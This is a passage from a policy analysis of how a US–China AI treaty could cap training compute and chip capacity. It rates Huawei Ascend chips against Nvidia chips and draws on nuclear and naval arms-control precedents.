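Any rate per bit also assumes that formats of the same length are equally good. MXFP4, which the Ascend 950 series supports, and Nvidia's NVFP4 store the same values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative) but scale them differently. MXFP4 gives each group of 32 numbers a shared scaling factor that must be a power of two, while NVFP4 gives each group of 16 a more finely graded factor and applies a further factor to the whole array. NVFP4 therefore fits each group of numbers more closely.

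*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares NVFP4 and MXFP4 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. With Nvidia's software, NVFP4's final loss was 1.34% higher than BF16's, or 0.87% higher when the model's last four blocks were kept in BF16. MXFP4's final loss was 2.11% higher than BF16's in the best run and 6.53% higher in the worst. By the same rough conversion, a 4-bit operation is worth between 0.28, in the worst MXFP4 run, and 0.84, in the best NVFP4 run.

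The format doesn't explain all of these differences. The two MXFP4 runs differ in whether the software first spreads out unusually large values, and custom versions of NVFP4 ended with losses 2.2% to 2.9% above BF16, which is worse than the best MXFP4 run. Each figure is based on the loss for only the last batch of data, so small differences may be chance. But the MXFP4 results vary so widely that negotiators could not assign the format a rate without also specifying the software, which developers keep improving.

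Huawei's HiF8 and HiF4 formats add to the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues tested finished models, but during training small errors can accumulate over trillions of tokens. Each side would also argue for a low rate for its own formats, and counting every operation as one avoids that dispute.

### Which operations belong to a run

Even with a rule for number formats, the parties have to agree on which computation counts as training. Reinforcement learning is probably the largest item in dispute. The model produces many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and learns from the ones that score well. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, because the model only computes an output, while learning from a token takes about 6.

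Suppose the 12-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of rollouts and learns from a tenth of them. Generation takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations and learning takes 7.2 × 10²². The MIRI draft prohibits post-training (any training after the initial run) above 10²³ operations. This run is legal if only the learning counts, but it is about three times the limit if the rollouts count too. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run but don't mention rollouts, and the California law doesn't mention them either. The Commission's general rule counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would include rollouts.

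The Commission requires providers that train on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, to count the operations that generated it, including those spent on discarded samples. Providers don't have to count the operations behind synthetic data that anyone can access, or those used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

These exemptions are reasonable in a disclosure law, but they would weaken a cap. Existing models would stay in use under the MIRI draft. If their training doesn't count, each side can use its best old model to teach new ones, and the side with the stronger old models gains more. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States, so the exemption would have favoured American developers then. Exempting public data is less one-sided, since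 both countries can train on it.

Counting recomputation could put developers who use Huawei's chips at a disadvantage. During training, a chip stores each layer's intermediate results until it needs them to calculate corrections. If memory is short, it can discard them and recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the total from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. The Commission excludes this extra work, and the model formula does so automatically. Inspectors who counted operations on the chips would include it, so a developer who recomputed everything would reach the cap after only three quarters of the intended training. The 910C has less than half the B300's memory, so Chinese developers would probably have to recompute more often or spread the model over more chips.

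The cap also needs a rule for merged models. A developer could train two models with 9 × 10²³ operations each, both under the cap, and average their parameters. The Commission adds the two runs together, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and simple averaging may fall outside that definition.

The cap does not limit the computation used to run a model after training. With 10²⁴ operations, the amount the cap allows for training, the 12-billion-parameter model can write about 42 trillion tokens, and its owner can use that amount repeatedly. If the United States had the sevenfold lead in capacity from Rhodium Group's lower projection, it could run about seven times as many copies of an equally capable model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. A limit on training operations would not reduce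 that advantage, however carefully the parties counted them.

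## Rating a chip by its specification or by the work it delivers

A cap on capacity requires rating chips before anyone trains on them. Negotiators can rate a chip by its peak speed, which inspectors can read from its design, or by the throughput it delivers on real work, which determines how fast it trains models. One Huawei Ascend 910C is worth about 0.8 of an Nvidia H100 by peak speed, but between 0.5 and 0.7 by delivered throughput, according to the few published measurements.

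### How developers measure delivered work

Delivered throughput is peak speed multiplied by utilization. For training, developers usually measure utilization as model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the operations the model needs, about six per active parameter for each training token, so a chip gets no credit for recomputing discarded results or waiting on other chips. Anyone who knows the model's architecture and training speed can calculate MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that it doesn't come from a hardware counter. Inspectors would therefore have to trust the developer's speed logs or run the job themselves.

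An MFU figure is meaningful only alongside the peak speed used to calculate it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, measured 48.0% on 910Cs. Judging by their logs, they used a peak of 353 trillion operations per second per die, or 706 trillion per chip. Huawei's other documents suggest a higher peak of 752 trillion per chip. Each chip delivered 339 trillion operations per second, which is 48% of the lower peak but 45% of the higher one. Multiplying the published 48% by 752 trillion would therefore overstate the chip's work by about 7%.

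### Published training results

Huawei's largest published runs probably used the 910B, the generation before the 910C. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model trained on 8,192 chips. Huawei's engineers raised MFU from 43% to over 52% by merging processing steps and overlapping communication with arithmetic. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which needs much more communication because its parts are spread across the chips. Its MFU was 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative gain in MFU on a smaller model.

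Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, compared their own training software on the 910C with Megatron, a widely used framework. *ForgeTrain* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. He, Chen and colleagues had AI coding agents write training software from scratch for one model and one type of chip at a time, on both H100s and Ascend 910s, and compared it with the standard framework for each chip. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which presents a set of Turkish legal models, reports the utilization that one group of ordinary Nvidia users achieved on H100s.

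| Source | Chips | Model | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion parameters, dense | 43%, then over 52% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | about 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion, mixture of experts | 30.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 Ascend 910C | 7 billion, dense | 35.7% standard, 48.0% new software |
| Sun and colleagues | 384 Ascend 910C | 505 billion, mixture of experts | 19.1% |
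| He and colleagues | 2 Ascend 910 | 1 billion, dense | 40.2% standard, 46.4% AI-written |
| He and colleagues | 2 H100 | 1 billion, dense | 48.5% standard, 50.8% AI-written |
| He and colleagues | 8 H100 | 8 billion, dense | 48.7% standard, 51.2% AI-written |
| He and colleagues | 8 H100 | 16 billion, mixture of experts | 23.5% standard, 27.6% AI-written |
| *Mecellem Models* | H100 | 1.7 and 4 billion, dense | 19% to 21% |

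The results vary more within each maker's chips than between the two makers. The 910C ranges from 19% to 48% and the H100 from 19% to 51%, depending on the model and the software. Huawei's best large run beats many Nvidia runs, although the companies with the biggest Nvidia clusters rarely publish their figures. The newest Nvidia hardware isn't necessarily better used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports reaching 21% of the B300's 16-bit peak.

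MFU measured over a smooth stretch of training also leaves out failures. Beam's 21% fell to 18% once its developers included the slow steps after restarts. Reliability used to be a serious weakness of Ascend clusters. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. More recent runs have gone better. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes refining a DeepSeek-V4 model on 910Cs for 800 steps without skipping any, though this was a short job on a small cluster.

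### What a 910C is worth

He and colleagues ran the same 1-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910. The Ascend's utilization was 0.83 of the H100's with standard software and 0.91 with AI-written software. If those ratios hold for the 910C, whose peak is 0.76 of an H100's, one 910C does 0.63 to 0.69 as much training work as an H100. However, they don't say which version of the 910 they used, and they could not confirm that Huawei's standard software counts operations the same way as theirs.

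Sun and colleagues did specify the 910C, so their 7-billion-parameter run can usefully be compared with the 8-billion-parameter run on H100s. Both used 16-bit arithmetic and text sequences of the same length. With standard software, the 910C delivered 252 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 482 trillion, a ratio of 0.52. With the newer software, they delivered 339 and 506 trillion, a ratio of 0.67. The models differ, and the 910C run used eight times as many chips, which usually lowers utilization.

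For inference, meaning the use of a finished model, Huawei's Ascend 910C is usually said to deliver 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. The figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, which attributes it to DeepSeek's researchers but doesn't name the model, number format or test conditions. The article adds that hand-tuned software could raise it. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses the same figure to compare the chips for training. It later says the H100 is "60 percent better", which would make a 910C worth 0.63 of an H100 rather than 0.60, but this slip matters less than applying an inference figure to training.

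Suppose a treaty allows each side one million H100-equivalents, and China fills its share with 910Cs.

| Basis for the rating | One 910C in H100s | 910Cs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 0.76 | 1.32 million |
| Dense training, newer software on both | 0.67 | 1.49 million |
| Inference, figure attributed to DeepSeek | 0.60 | 1.67 million |
| Dense training, standard software on both | 0.52 | 1.91 million |

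At the higher estimate of the 910C's peak, 800 trillion operations per second, the rate would be 0.81 and China could have 1.24 million chips. Choosing between the peak and a delivered rating could therefore change China's allowance by more than half a million chips. But choosing between two delivered ratings, both from real training runs, also changes it by up to 420,000.

### The claim that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip

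A second comparison from DeepSeek, on newer hardware, comes from a transcript of a private meeting between the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which circulated online in July 2026. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that Liang described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips as equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. This account is second-hand. It cites a Bloomberg report that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is genuine but doesn't confirm the number.

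Even if Liang made the four-to-one remark, it probably isn't a measurement. He mentioned the Ascend 950 series, and the B300's 16-bit peak is 4.1 times that of the top 950DT, so the ratio could have come from the specifications. The same calculation for the 910C gives three to one. He doesn't appear to have said which task he was comparing.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham built their own model of the hardware and concluded that four to one is reasonable for inference, where they estimate three to five, but that one GB300 (the B300 in Nvidia's large racks) does the training work of eight to ten Ascends. The training estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. They calculate that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about five days, which requires each chip to deliver about 1,100 trillion operations per second. Beam's developers measured about 470 trillion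 on the B300. An efficient 8-bit run might reach the higher speed, but at Beam's speed the ratio would be close to four. For the Ascends, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume the 30% from *Pangu Ultra MoE*, a result from an older chip. Neither Liang's ratio nor theirs is reliable enough to put in a treaty.

### Why delivered throughput would be fairer

If a treaty counts a 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and the chip does only 0.67 of an H100's work, a full Chinese allowance does 88% as much training as an equal American one. If the chip does only 0.52 of an H100's work, the figure falls to 69%. Chinese negotiators could fairly object that they were giving up real capacity because the treaty counted performance their chips had only on data sheets. Epoch AI calls its own H100-equivalents an on-paper comparison and thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than they suggest, because CANN,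 Huawei's software for programming its chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

The strength of this objection depends on what causes the gap. Slow links or scarce memory last for a chip's whole life, so a rating that ignores them stays unfair, but software can improve within months. Sun and colleagues trained 34% faster on the same 910Cs by changing only the software. Software that He and colleagues' agents wrote for the Ascend overtook the standard framework after only three to five accepted rounds of changes, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on the H100. Much of the 910C's shortfall may therefore be temporary.

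A peak rating also suits a security treaty because it is an upper limit on what the other side could do with its chips, however much its software improves. If the rating is unfair to one side, that side can reduce the unfairness by improving its own software, without anyone's permission.

### What goes wrong with a delivered rating

The lower a chip's measured throughput, the more of those chips its owner may keep. China could submit the standard-software result, which is genuine, get a rating of 0.52 and install 1.91 million 910Cs. Switching to the newer software would then give it the training capacity of about 1.28 million H100s, 28% over the cap.

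The United States would have the same incentive. If the H100 does badly in the test, each 910C counts as more H100s, and China is allowed fewer of them. An H100 running at about 20% of its specified speed, as Mecellem's developers achieved, delivers about 200 trillion operations per second. A well-run 910C would then count as 1.7 H100s.

Even an honest test result would soon be out of date. Suppose the treaty caps current delivered throughput, and China is exactly at its limit when a software update makes its chips 34% faster. China would have to switch off about a quarter of them or be in breach, even though it had added no hardware. Inspectors would probably miss the update, since it changes nothing they can see. Serving software can change throughput even more. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

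A chip's delivered throughput also depends on the job. *TurboGR* (2026) reports training results for recommendation models on one version of the 910B, where MFU ranged from 0.4% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training an Italian language model on Nvidia A100s averaged 21% in the main phase, about 14% on longer texts, and well under 10% in post-training. A rating based on the main phase would therefore be a poor guide to throughput in reinforcement learning, which now takes up a growing share of developers' computing.

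### Could both sides use the same benchmark?

A shared test would at least replace each side's own choice of evidence. MLPerf is the best-known public benchmark for AI hardware. Its training tests time how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. This is an advantage over MFU, because a chip that saves time by using very low-precision number formats gets credit only if the model still reaches that quality. Nvidia enters regularly, but entry is voluntary, companies enter to show their products at their best, and none of the Ascend figures above comes from MLPerf. A treaty would need to make testing compulsory and deal with companies that want a low score so that their chips count for less under the cap.

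The choice of test model would be contentious. Before training Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited Ascend chips. Among the eight best, one ran nearly 15% faster than another that differed only in having five more layers. If the test used a model that an American company had designed for Nvidia's chips, it would understate how well the Ascend performs for Chinese developers, who can design models to suit it. Each side could nominate several models, covering dense and mixture-of-experts training, reinforcement learning and serving, but the parties would still have to agree how much each result counts.

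They would also need to measure time the same way. To calculate utilization on GPUs such as Nvidia's, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark that covers several makers' chips, divides by the full duration of each training step. For Google's TPUs, it divides only by the time spent on operations that contain counted arithmetic, which leaves out idle time. In Sun and colleagues' mixture-of-experts run, the chips were computing for only 65% of each step, so counting just that time would raise the reported utilization from 19% to about 29%. A joint test should time the whole job, including restarts.

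Cluster size also matters. He and colleagues measured 40.2% for standard software on two Ascends and 33.6% on 32 in a separate experiment with the same model. The protocol would also have to define "chip". *SLAI T-Rex* describes a cluster of eight machines as having 128 910Cs, but Sun and colleagues count 128 dies, or 64 chips, in their eight-machine cluster. If both groups used the same type of machine, a comparison of the two papers' headline numbers could be off by a factor of two.

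The best defence against deliberate underperformance is probably to let each side tune the other's chips. Inspectors would pick chips at random from working data centres, engineers from both countries would have a fixed period to speed them up, and the fastest valid result would set the rating. AI coding agents have made this more practical. But each government would have to give a rival's engineers close access to its hardware and low-level software, and the rating would still become outdated as the software improved.

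### A discount that expires

A simpler compromise is to start from the peak and subtract a fixed percentage for weaker software, with the discount ending on a date set in the treaty. The peak is easy to check, and nobody has to run a test after signing. The measurements above imply a discount of 12% to 31% for the 910C. The lower figure is better because Sun and colleagues have already shown that the chip can perform at that level, and Chinese developers could close part of the remaining gap by adopting better software.

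With a 12% discount, each 910C would count as 0.67 of an H100, and China could keep 1.49 million of them. When the discount ended, China's limit would fall to 1.32 million, so it would have to retire nearly 180,000 chips or give up other capacity. Its government would press hard to extend the discount. Reducing the discount by three percentage points a year over four years would limit the loss to about 45,000 chips a year, which normal retirements might cover.

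The discount should apply only to chip types already in service when the treaty takes effect. Otherwise, because every new chip starts with immature software, Huawei could claim a new discount for each generation, and American negotiators could cite Beam's 21% to claim one for the B300. Four years may also be too long. On He and colleagues' model, AI-written software cut the utilization gap between the Ascend and the H100 from 17% to 9%. If developers can repeat that on large clusters, the discount would soon give China extra capacity instead of correcting an unfair rating.

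## Counting chips with an agreed rating for each type

Once the parties have agreed what each chip is worth, they can write the cap as a count. Inspectors count the chips of each type, multiply by that type's rating and add up the results:

counted total = sum over types of (number of chips × agreed rating)

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without seeing what they compute. Agreeing on a rating for each type is harder. A treaty could avoid ratings by capping only the number of chips, but that would heavily favor the side with faster chips.

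### What a raw count leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips and Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, a ratio of about four to one. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 23 million and 880,000, a ratio of about 26 to one. The average Nvidia chip counts as 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend as 0.59.

Suppose a treaty let each side add 1.5 million chips a year. With this year's mix of chips, the United States would add 5.8 million H100-equivalents and China 880,000, a ratio of almost seven to one. If Nvidia then made only Rubins, the ratio would be about 15 to one.

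Even the chip count depends on whether "chip" means a die or a package. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

The totals also depend on the rating method. Epoch AI describes its conversion as based on TPP, but it divides each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's (or the 16-bit speeds, for the 910C). That makes a B300 worth 2.3 H100s. Under TPP, the export-control formula, a B300 is worth 3.4 because the formula counts its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. If Nvidia's output is only B300s and Rubins, Epoch AI's total implies that about a quarter are Rubins. Rating the same chips by TPP would raise the American total to about 28 million and the ratio to about 33 to one.

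Chip counts are uncertain too. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and, unless it got more foreign high-bandwidth memory, fewer than a million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is much higher, partly because half of the chips are 950PRs, which probably use a type of memory that is easier to get. Forecasts can miss a design change like this, so a treaty would need each side to declare its chips and let the other check.

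### How nuclear treaties count warheads

Negotiators of nuclear treaties had a similar problem, because one missile may carry a single warhead and another ten. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but inspectors never counted them all. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) explains that each side counted the other's missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers. Each side assumed that every working launcher held a missile, then multiplied the count for each type by an agreed number of warheads.

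For most missiles, the agreed number was the most warheads the type had carried in tests. The treaty text (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*) prohibited deploying a missile with more warheads than that and let inspectors examine individual missiles to confirm this. The rating was therefore a ceiling, and the two sides could calculate most of the total by counting large objects that are hard to hide.

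This made the count less accurate. A country that loaded fewer warheads got no credit unless it lowered the number for a whole base at a time, and for larger reductions it also had to destroy the platforms that held the warheads. The United States had emptied 100 silos by 2008, but they still counted as full because it hadn't demolished them.

Bombers got a discount instead. In New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia changed the rules for both missiles and bombers.

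| Item | Most it could carry | Count under START | Count under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | depends on type | usually the most tested on that type | warheads actually on board |
| US bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 20 missiles | 10 | 1 |
| Soviet or Russian bomber with such missiles | 16 missiles | 8 | 1 |
| Other nuclear bombers | 16 or more weapons | 1 | 1 |

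START's discount for cruise-missile bombers covered only the first 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. Each additional bomber counted as the full number of missiles it was equipped to carry. Negotiators could likewise apply a software discount to only an agreed number of Ascend chips, instead of ending the discount on a set date.

New START counted missile warheads more accurately, but checking the counts required more access. Each side declared its total and could inspect the other's bases up to ten times a year. The hosts first had to list the warheads on every missile at the base, and then the inspectors chose one missile at random to check. They never saw most of the warheads, but a country that hid extra ones risked being caught at every inspection.

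New START counts bomber weapons less accurately than START did. Under the treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead. Fifty American bombers able to carry 20 cruise missiles each could deliver 1,000 weapons, but they count as 50, where START would have counted 500. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day. Inspectors would have found none aboard, so the negotiators had to choose an arbitrary number. New Paradigms Forum's critical essay *The “New START” Agreement* argued that because of this rule the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all.

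START's missile rule is the better model for chips because a rating based on peak speed also sets a ceiling, and inspectors can apply it without watching the chip run. A flat value like New START's "one per bomber" would bring back the problem of the raw count.

### The cruiser yardstick

In the 1920s the British and American navies tried to agree on equal cruiser fleets, but they wanted different ships. The Americans wanted large cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, many of them smaller, to patrol their trade routes. Talks in Geneva failed over this disagreement in 1927.

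The American solution was a formula, known as the yardstick, for expressing one kind of cruiser in terms of the other. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) traces the idea to a State Department meeting in February 1929, where Admiral Jones suggested valuing smaller cruisers against the 10,000-ton ship. In April the American delegate in Geneva, Hugh Gibson, proposed adjusting each cruiser's tonnage for its age and guns. TIME reported that the conference adjourned without debating the formula, and that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it.

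The Americans didn't agree on the values. Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board, the navy's panel of senior advisers, said 50%. If these factors are simply multiplied, a 20-year-old, 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns counts as 4,032 tons by Jones's figures and 3,360 with the board's age factor. The board doubted the idea and preferred to limit plain tonnage in each category of ship.

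Braisted credits the yardstick with bringing the two governments back to negotiations and eventually to an agreement. But the American proposal of February 1930, reported in a newspaper on Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, was a simple trade. The United States would have 18 large cruisers to Britain's 15, and Britain would get an extra 42,000 tons of small ones. If that was an even exchange, a ton of small cruiser was worth about 0.7 of a ton of large cruiser. The yardstick succeeded as diplomacy because it let both governments accept equality between different fleets, but it did not become the unit of the deal. Every factor in it was open to argument, and each choice helped one navy.

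Chips are easier to rate than cruisers because engineers can measure their arithmetic speed in a laboratory. A rating that also combined memory, links and age into one number would have the same problem as the yardstick.

### Centrifuges in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers mostly avoided equating unlike machines, though people sometimes suggest it as a precedent for doing so. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it, and newer types work several times as fast as older ones. For ten years, the deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 machines of its oldest type, the IR-1. Iran had to store its roughly 1,000 faster IR-2m machines under international monitoring and could use newer types only in small numbers, for research.

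Engineers have a common measure of enrichment, the separative work unit, which negotiators used to estimate how quickly Iran could make material for a bomb. But the deal's main limit was a count of one type of machine, which inspectors could check easily. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal.

The United States and China couldn't copy this directly, because one of them would have to give up its own chips. But they could put rare or obsolete types into monitored storage, which would leave fewer ratings to argue about.

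### National limits in TPP

The United States has already used a rating to set national limits on chips. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, gave most countries outside a group of close allies a default allocation of 790 million TPP of imported chips through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s or 14,600 B300s. China got no allocation because Washington was already blocking such exports to it.

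The government announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before the restrictions were due to take effect (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*). The rule shows that officials can write a quantity limit in TPP, but not whether such a limit works.

An American rule of January 2026 on selling chips such as the H200 to China also uses TPP. Exporters must certify that the total TPP they ship to China will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers. An independent laboratory must also test a representative sample to confirm the chip's specifications. Mortlock and colleagues point out that this suggests the government was not satisfied with the exporters' own word. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, so a mutual treaty would need a joint laboratory instead.

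### Building a ratings table

A treaty could combine these methods in a table that gives each chip type a fixed value. The Ascend 950DT is a good test of such a table because its grades have 36, 32 or 28 active cores and either 144 or 96 GB of memory.

The parties first have to decide what counts as a separate type. START used numerical thresholds, listed in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. A missile was a new type if, for example, its launch weight or length differed by at least 10% from those of every earlier type, or its first-stage diameter by 5%. A 10% threshold on TPP would make the three core counts separate types, since the rating falls by 11% from 36 cores to 32 and by 13% from 32 to 28. At 20%, the 36-core and 32-core versions would be one type, and Huawei could replace 32-core chips with 36-core ones without changing its count.

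The definition should apply to the packaged accelerator, not the die. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which it could use in either the 910B or the 910C. Under START, a missile counted from when it first left its factory, and a chip could similarly count from when it leaves the packaging plant. Loose dies would then need to be declared separately.

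Next, each side declares the specifications of each of its chip types. The January 2026 rule already requires American exporters to report a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. A treaty form should add the number of cores on the die, the number switched on and the clock speed. It should also list matrix and vector speeds separately, because Huawei's totals include both.

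With Huawei's declared speeds, the table would look like this. The last column applies each rating to the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

| Active cores | BF16 speed (trillion per second) | TPP | In H100s | 950DTs per B300 | 320,000 chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 547 | 8,752 | 0.55 | 6.2 | 177,000 |
| 32 | 486 | 7,776 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 157,000 |
| 28 | 425 | 6,800 | 0.43 | 7.9 | 138,000 |

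Memory size doesn't affect these values, so the two versions with the same core count can share a rating. The table should still record memory size in case the treaty also limits memory.

A single rating for every 950DT would be simpler but easy to exploit. If the parties chose the middle rating, Huawei could sell only 36-core chips, each with almost 13% more capacity than its rating. If they chose the top rating, an operator's 28-core chips would count as 29% more capacity than they had. This may be common at first, since Epoch AI assumes that this year's 950DTs have 96 GB, and Huawei's own 96 GB systems use the slower grades.

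Under START, if some bombers of a type carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as carrying them unless the others were visibly different. A similar rule for chips would count every 950DT as having 36 cores unless its owner could show that it had fewer.

CSET thinks Huawei reduced the number of active cores on the 910B probably because of poor manufacturing yields or limited factory capacity. A defective core can't be switched back on, but a maker may also disable working cores to fill orders for a cheaper version. If it does this in software, a later update could turn a 28-core chip into a 36-core one. The lower rating should therefore apply only where the maker has disabled the cores physically, for instance by burning out connections on the die. START required the destruction of warhead platforms for the same reason.

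### Testing samples and settling disputes

Engineers from both countries would then test some of the chips. They could run the same calculation on each sample and on a reference chip known to have 36 working cores. A short test should tell the grades apart, because they differ by more than 10% and Huawei states that its servers' measured performance should be within 1% of the specification.

New START's inspection method would work here. The operator first declares the grade of every chip by serial number, and the inspectors then choose which ones to test. If a fraction *f* of the chips is faster than declared, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of *n* is:

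chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the declared chips are falsely graded, testing 59 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the false ones were 36-core chips declared as 28-core chips, the cheating would add only 1.4% to the fleet's real capacity. Fairly small samples can therefore limit the effect of false grades, as long as inspectors can choose from all the declared chips. These tests would not find undeclared chips, which are a much bigger danger.

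After the tests, the parties would enter the chip type's rating in the table. They would base it on peak speed, less any agreed discount for delivered performance.

A new type of chip needs a rating before anyone has tested it. Under START, a new missile counted as having the most warheads it had carried in tests. That rule alone would have let a country test with few warheads and add more later. For most new missiles with several warheads, the treaty therefore also set a minimum, based on 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can carry) divided by the weight of its lightest tested warhead. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and 150 kg warheads would count as having at least five, even if its owner had tested it with three.

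For chips, the minimum could be the speed of the die with every core working, so that a maker couldn't get a low rating by submitting a slow sample. Until testing is complete, a chip's rating could be the highest speed its maker has advertised. On Huawei's announced figures, the Ascend 960 would start at a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H100. Rubin would start at 200,000 if the parties used Nvidia's advertised sparse speed, 43% above its dense rating of 140,000. Nvidia's customers would want the lower rating, which would give the American side a reason to offer the chip for testing quickly.

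START sent disputes to a joint commission. For missiles with a fundamentally new front section, the two sides had to agree on whether the 40% rule applied, and the tested number applied until they did. A chip treaty also needs a default rating, or a country could install thousands of chips while their rating was in dispute. But a high default gives the other country a reason to delay. If all 320,000 950DTs had 28 cores and the United States refused to accept the evidence, China would lose about 39,000 H100-equivalents of its allowance until the dispute ended. The default should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, and the joint laboratory's measurement should then apply even if one government still objects.

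## Capping chip area and wafers

A treaty could avoid rating every chip's speed by limiting the silicon that does the computing. It could cap the total area of the processor dies in each fleet, or the number of wafers each side uses. A wafer is the round slice of silicon on which a factory prints many dies at once. Silicon area becomes computing speed through a product of four terms:

speed = area × transistor density × design efficiency × clock speed

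Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre and depends mainly on the manufacturing process. Design efficiency is the number of operations the chip completes per transistor in each clock cycle, and it usually rises when the chip switches to a shorter number format. An area cap limits only chip area, so it treats the two fleets alike only if transistor density, clock speed and design efficiency multiply to about the same figure on both sides.

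### Measuring an opened chip

Area appeals to negotiators because it is a fixed physical property. An Ascend 950DT has about 800 mm² of logic silicon whether it computes in BF16 or FP4, and no software update can change that. Inspectors could open a few randomly chosen packages and measure the dies. US export rules already use die area, though only as the divisor in a measure called performance density.

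Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each and the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, have two dies that are each near the maximum size chipmaking machines can print, roughly 850 mm². Measuring the dies would therefore distinguish a 910C from a 950, but not a 950PR from a 950DT, which share a die, or a 28-core 950DT from a 36-core one that is 29% faster.

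The parties would also have to decide which dies count. CSET's measurement of the first Ascend 910 left out a separate input/output die because that die used a much older manufacturing process. The 32 AI cores took up only about 182 mm², or 40%, of the 456 mm² compute die. If a treaty counted compute dies alone, designers would have a reason to move everything except arithmetic onto other dies. Nvidia is already doing this for engineering reasons. Rubin has separate dies for input and output, and Nvidia expects that moving some memory-control circuits into the memory stacks of later chips will free up 25% more compute-die area.

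### How much speed an equal area allows

By area, one B300 counts as about 2.1 950DTs (1,700 ÷ 800 mm²), but in FP8 it is as fast as 4.4 of them. The 950DT performs 1.3 trillion FP8 operations per second per square millimetre (1,034 ÷ 800), and the B300 performs 2.6 trillion (4,500 ÷ 1,700).

Suppose each side may hold 1.7 billion mm² of logic silicon, enough for a million B300s. China could fill its share with 2.1 million top-grade 950DTs. Its fleet would have 52% of the American fleet's speed in BF16, 49% in FP8 and 32% in FP4. The number of chips each side may hold no longer depends on the number format, but the gap in speed between the two fleets still does.

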